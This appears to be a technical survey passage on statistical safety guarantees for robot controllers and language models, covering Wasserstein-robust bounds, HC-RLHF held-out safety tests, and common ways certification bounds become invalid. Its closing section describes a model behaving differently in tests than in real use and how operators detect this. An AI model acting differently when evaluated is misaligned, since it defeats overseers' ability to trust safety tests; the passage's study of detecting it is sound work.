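Sometimes engineers can enforce part of the allowance instead of estimating it. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) puts a fast adaptive controller beneath a planner. The controller counteracts unmodeled forces and keeps the distribution of the system's state within a known Wasserstein distance of the planner's prediction. To get the full allowance, the planner adds this distance to a second radius, which is estimated from sensor samples and covers uncertainty about the obstacles.

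This avoids the problem that a running controller sees only one state at each moment and so cannot sample the state's distribution. The theory requires that the unknown forces be globally Lipschitz and that obstacles not react to the system, although people in a warehouse do react to robots. The guarantee also applies to each planning step separately, so for a run of 100 steps, Boole's inequality would again require 0.05% per step to get 5% overall. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version that requires known Lipschitz constants for the unknown forces. For a learned policy, a lower-level controller could compensate for worn tires or a heavy load, but not for a shifted camera.

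### A held-out safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, which builds the test into the training procedure. It splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. During training, the average harm score plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below a threshold τ. This added margin makes the model more likely to pass the later test, since repeated optimization on the same prompts tends to make a model look safer than it is. The finished model then answers the safety prompts, and the procedure computes an upper confidence bound on its average harm score. If the bound exceeds τ, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

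The experiments used 4,000 safety prompts and allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. Thirty independent trials without an unsafe result would limit the failure rate to 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the allowed 10%, but these trials resampled the same data and were not fully independent. In a single run at each of five thresholds with a Llama model, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 unseen prompts, a GPT judge found HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

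The guarantee covers only the average of a learned harm score, so it can hold even if some responses are very harmful. It also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts unless a few scores are extreme. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for bounded scores. For scores between −20 and 20, this alternative would add 0.68 to the measured average.

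The safety test could easily become a chance constraint if it counted harmful responses and applied the binomial bound. With 40 harmful responses among 4,000, the bound at 90% confidence would be about 1.2%. This still assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release. Chittepu and colleagues leave changes in that mix to future work, so a developer would have to add an allowance for them, and even an allowance of 0.02 would again be larger than the sampling error.

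### Sets that contain whole trajectories

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) estimates which states a system can reach. The method uses N sampled trajectories to fit a set of states, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, for each time step. A penalty controls how many samples the sets may leave out to be smaller. The system can be unknown, so it could include a deep network.

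The method also allows every sampled trajectory to move by up to R and counts those that can then touch or leave the sets. From this count and N, it computes a bound ε̄ on the probability that a new trajectory, moved by up to R, leaves the sets at *any* time step. Under a shift of Wasserstein size r, the bound becomes

**ε̄ + r/R**

by the same argument as for the robot's cutoff. If the sets stay clear of every obstacle, this also bounds the violation probability. An advantage over counting failures is that the operator can fit the sets once and compare them with many obstacle layouts. The price is that leaving a set counts as a failure even if nothing was nearby. The theory requires independent trajectories and a convex fitting problem with a unique solution, but the convexity concerns the shape of the sets and not the policy.

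Pantazis and Chong tested this on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 steps. They fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories, repeated this five times, and drew 3,000 new trajectories from a shifted distribution at most 0.0243 away. The observed exclusion rate stayed below the bound for all three shapes they tried. How much this result shows depends on R. In a related experiment they moved each state by up to 0.03. If the shift test used that value as R, in the same units, the second term alone would be 81%, so staying below the bound would show little. They acknowledge that the term can grow large for bigger shifts unless the designer retunes R.

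### A guarantee made during training

*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* puts the Wasserstein constraints into training. Its policies turn a forecast into yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an employee works a shift, by checking whether a linear score exceeds 0.5. A mixed-integer program chooses the policy and the training decisions together. The chance constraints are individual, so each shift has its own tolerance. Uncertainty can affect only the constraints' thresholds.

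In the staffing test, 40 employees had to cover 20 shifts. The policies were trained on 100 scenarios in which demand averaged 40% of its peak, then tested on demand averaging 77.5%. The costs include a $500 penalty for each unfilled place.

| Policy | Cost, same demand | Cost, higher demand |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates optimal schedules | $3,089 | $28,457 |
| Trained on costs and constraints | $1,017 | $14,018 |
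| The same, with a Wasserstein ball | $1,310 | $6,686 |

Under higher demand, the robust policy's cost was 76.5% lower than the imitation policy's, although about half of the original cost had already been removed before the ball of distributions was added. The formal guarantee does not explain the rest of the reduction, because the ball's radius was 0.011 and the measured change in distribution averaged 0.376 per work shift, about 34 times as much. The tolerance was also loose, allowing each constraint a 30% probability of violation. The robust policy still left 10.5 places unfilled per scenario under higher demand.

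If the demand distribution stays the same, testing the finished policy gives a much stronger bound. The robust policy had no shortage in 1,000 new scenarios, so the binomial bound on the joint violation probability is 0.3%: with 95% confidence, at most that share of scenarios have a shortage in any shift. This bound requires no assumption about how training found the weights.

### How a bound becomes invalid

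The arithmetic of these bounds is simple, so errors usually come from how people ran the test.

The most common mistake is reusing test data. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) measured the effect on bounds for randomized policies that look for failures in trained networks. The 95% bound held in 95.3% of tests for a policy fixed in advance, but in only 40.5% for the best of 20 policies picked using the same data. Chance predicts about this result, since 20 independent bounds all hold only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, and picking the best result tends to select a bound that is wrong. Dividing the 5% error among the 20 policies raised coverage to 98.1%. If no test run fails, this correction roughly doubles the number of runs each policy needs for the same bound.

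The same problem arises when an operator certifies one policy under many conditions. GS and colleagues test each policy over a grid of sensor and motor noise levels to map where it is safe. With 100 grid points and 95% confidence at each, up to five certificates could be wrong on average. To have 95% confidence that all 100 certificates hold, each grid point needs about 2.5 times as many runs.

Adding runs after a failure is a subtler form of reuse. Suppose an operator plans 59 runs, extends the test to 93 if one fails, and to 124 if a second fails. Each stage alone has at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that fails 5% of the time, but together they accept it 9.3% of the time. Bounds that stay valid whenever the test stops are somewhat wider, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* notes that the number of runs still scales the same way. A log of every policy and every run, including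 abandoned ones, would reveal both kinds of reuse. A much higher failure rate on a new test set is another sign.

Dependent episodes make the sample look larger than it is. If 3,000 runs come from 30 warehouse layouts and the layout determines whether the robot fails, the operator has 30 independent tests, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. GS and colleagues avoid this by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. When no run fails, the failure counts can't reveal dependence, but the margins can. If clearances are much more alike within a layout than across layouts, the runs are not independent. For a language model, 100 rewordings of one prompt are dependent in the same way, and in a chat the natural unit is a whole conversation.

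An automated grader adds errors of its own. If it misses half of all harmful responses, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of human labels. If the grader flags a share TPR of harmful responses and a share FPR of harmless ones, a true rate of ε corresponds to a flagged rate of

**FPR + (TPR − FPR) · ε**

For TPR = 90%, FPR = 2% and ε = 5%, the threshold is 6.4%. Their test then lowers it to allow for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR and in the flagged rate. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless human-labeled responses and 10,000 graded ones, the flagged rate must be below about 5.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 4.0%. Most of the drop from 6.4% to 5.5% comes from uncertainty about the FPR.

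This approach fails at a tolerance of 0.1%, because the flagged rates of a perfect model and one at the limit differ by only 0.09 percentage points, while the standard error of the false-positive estimate is 0.47 points. People could instead check every flagged response, about 200 of them for a perfect model, which leaves only the grader's misses to estimate. Disagreement between the grader and people on a random sample is a sign of grader error. The sample has to come from the policy under test, because a new policy may fail in ways that are new to the grader.

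A certificate is little evidence of safety if its radius was chosen after the result was known. The robot's bound was 2.95% and its tolerance 5%, so any total variation allowance up to 2.05% passes. An operator who chose a radius of 0.02 after seeing the 2.95% bound would have a certificate that could hardly have failed. The typical sign of this is a radius just below the largest one that passes, with no earlier record of the choice. The staffing study has a milder version of the problem, because it derived its candidate radii from the distance between the training data and the shifted test set, which nobody would know before the shift happened.

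Finally, a policy may behave differently in tests than in real use, even without any intent. A network may have learned to drive carefully wherever the images have the clean edges of a simulator, or a language model may have trained on prompts that look like safety tests. The binomial bound then holds only for tests. A total variation allowance doesn't help if some feature always distinguishes a test from real use, because the two distributions are then at the maximum distance of 1, however similar they look to a person. The Wasserstein distance may be tiny, but then a tiny change causes a large fall in the margin, so a valid L would have to be huge and the policy would fail certification.

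The operator can look for this by hiding tests among real tasks, removing the features that mark a test, and comparing margins in the two settings. Monitoring after release also quickly reveals a large gap between the failure rates in tests and in real use. If a policy that passed 3,000 tests without a failure fails in 5% of real runs, 59 real runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a real failure rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires 2,995 runs, and any failures in those runs happen near people.
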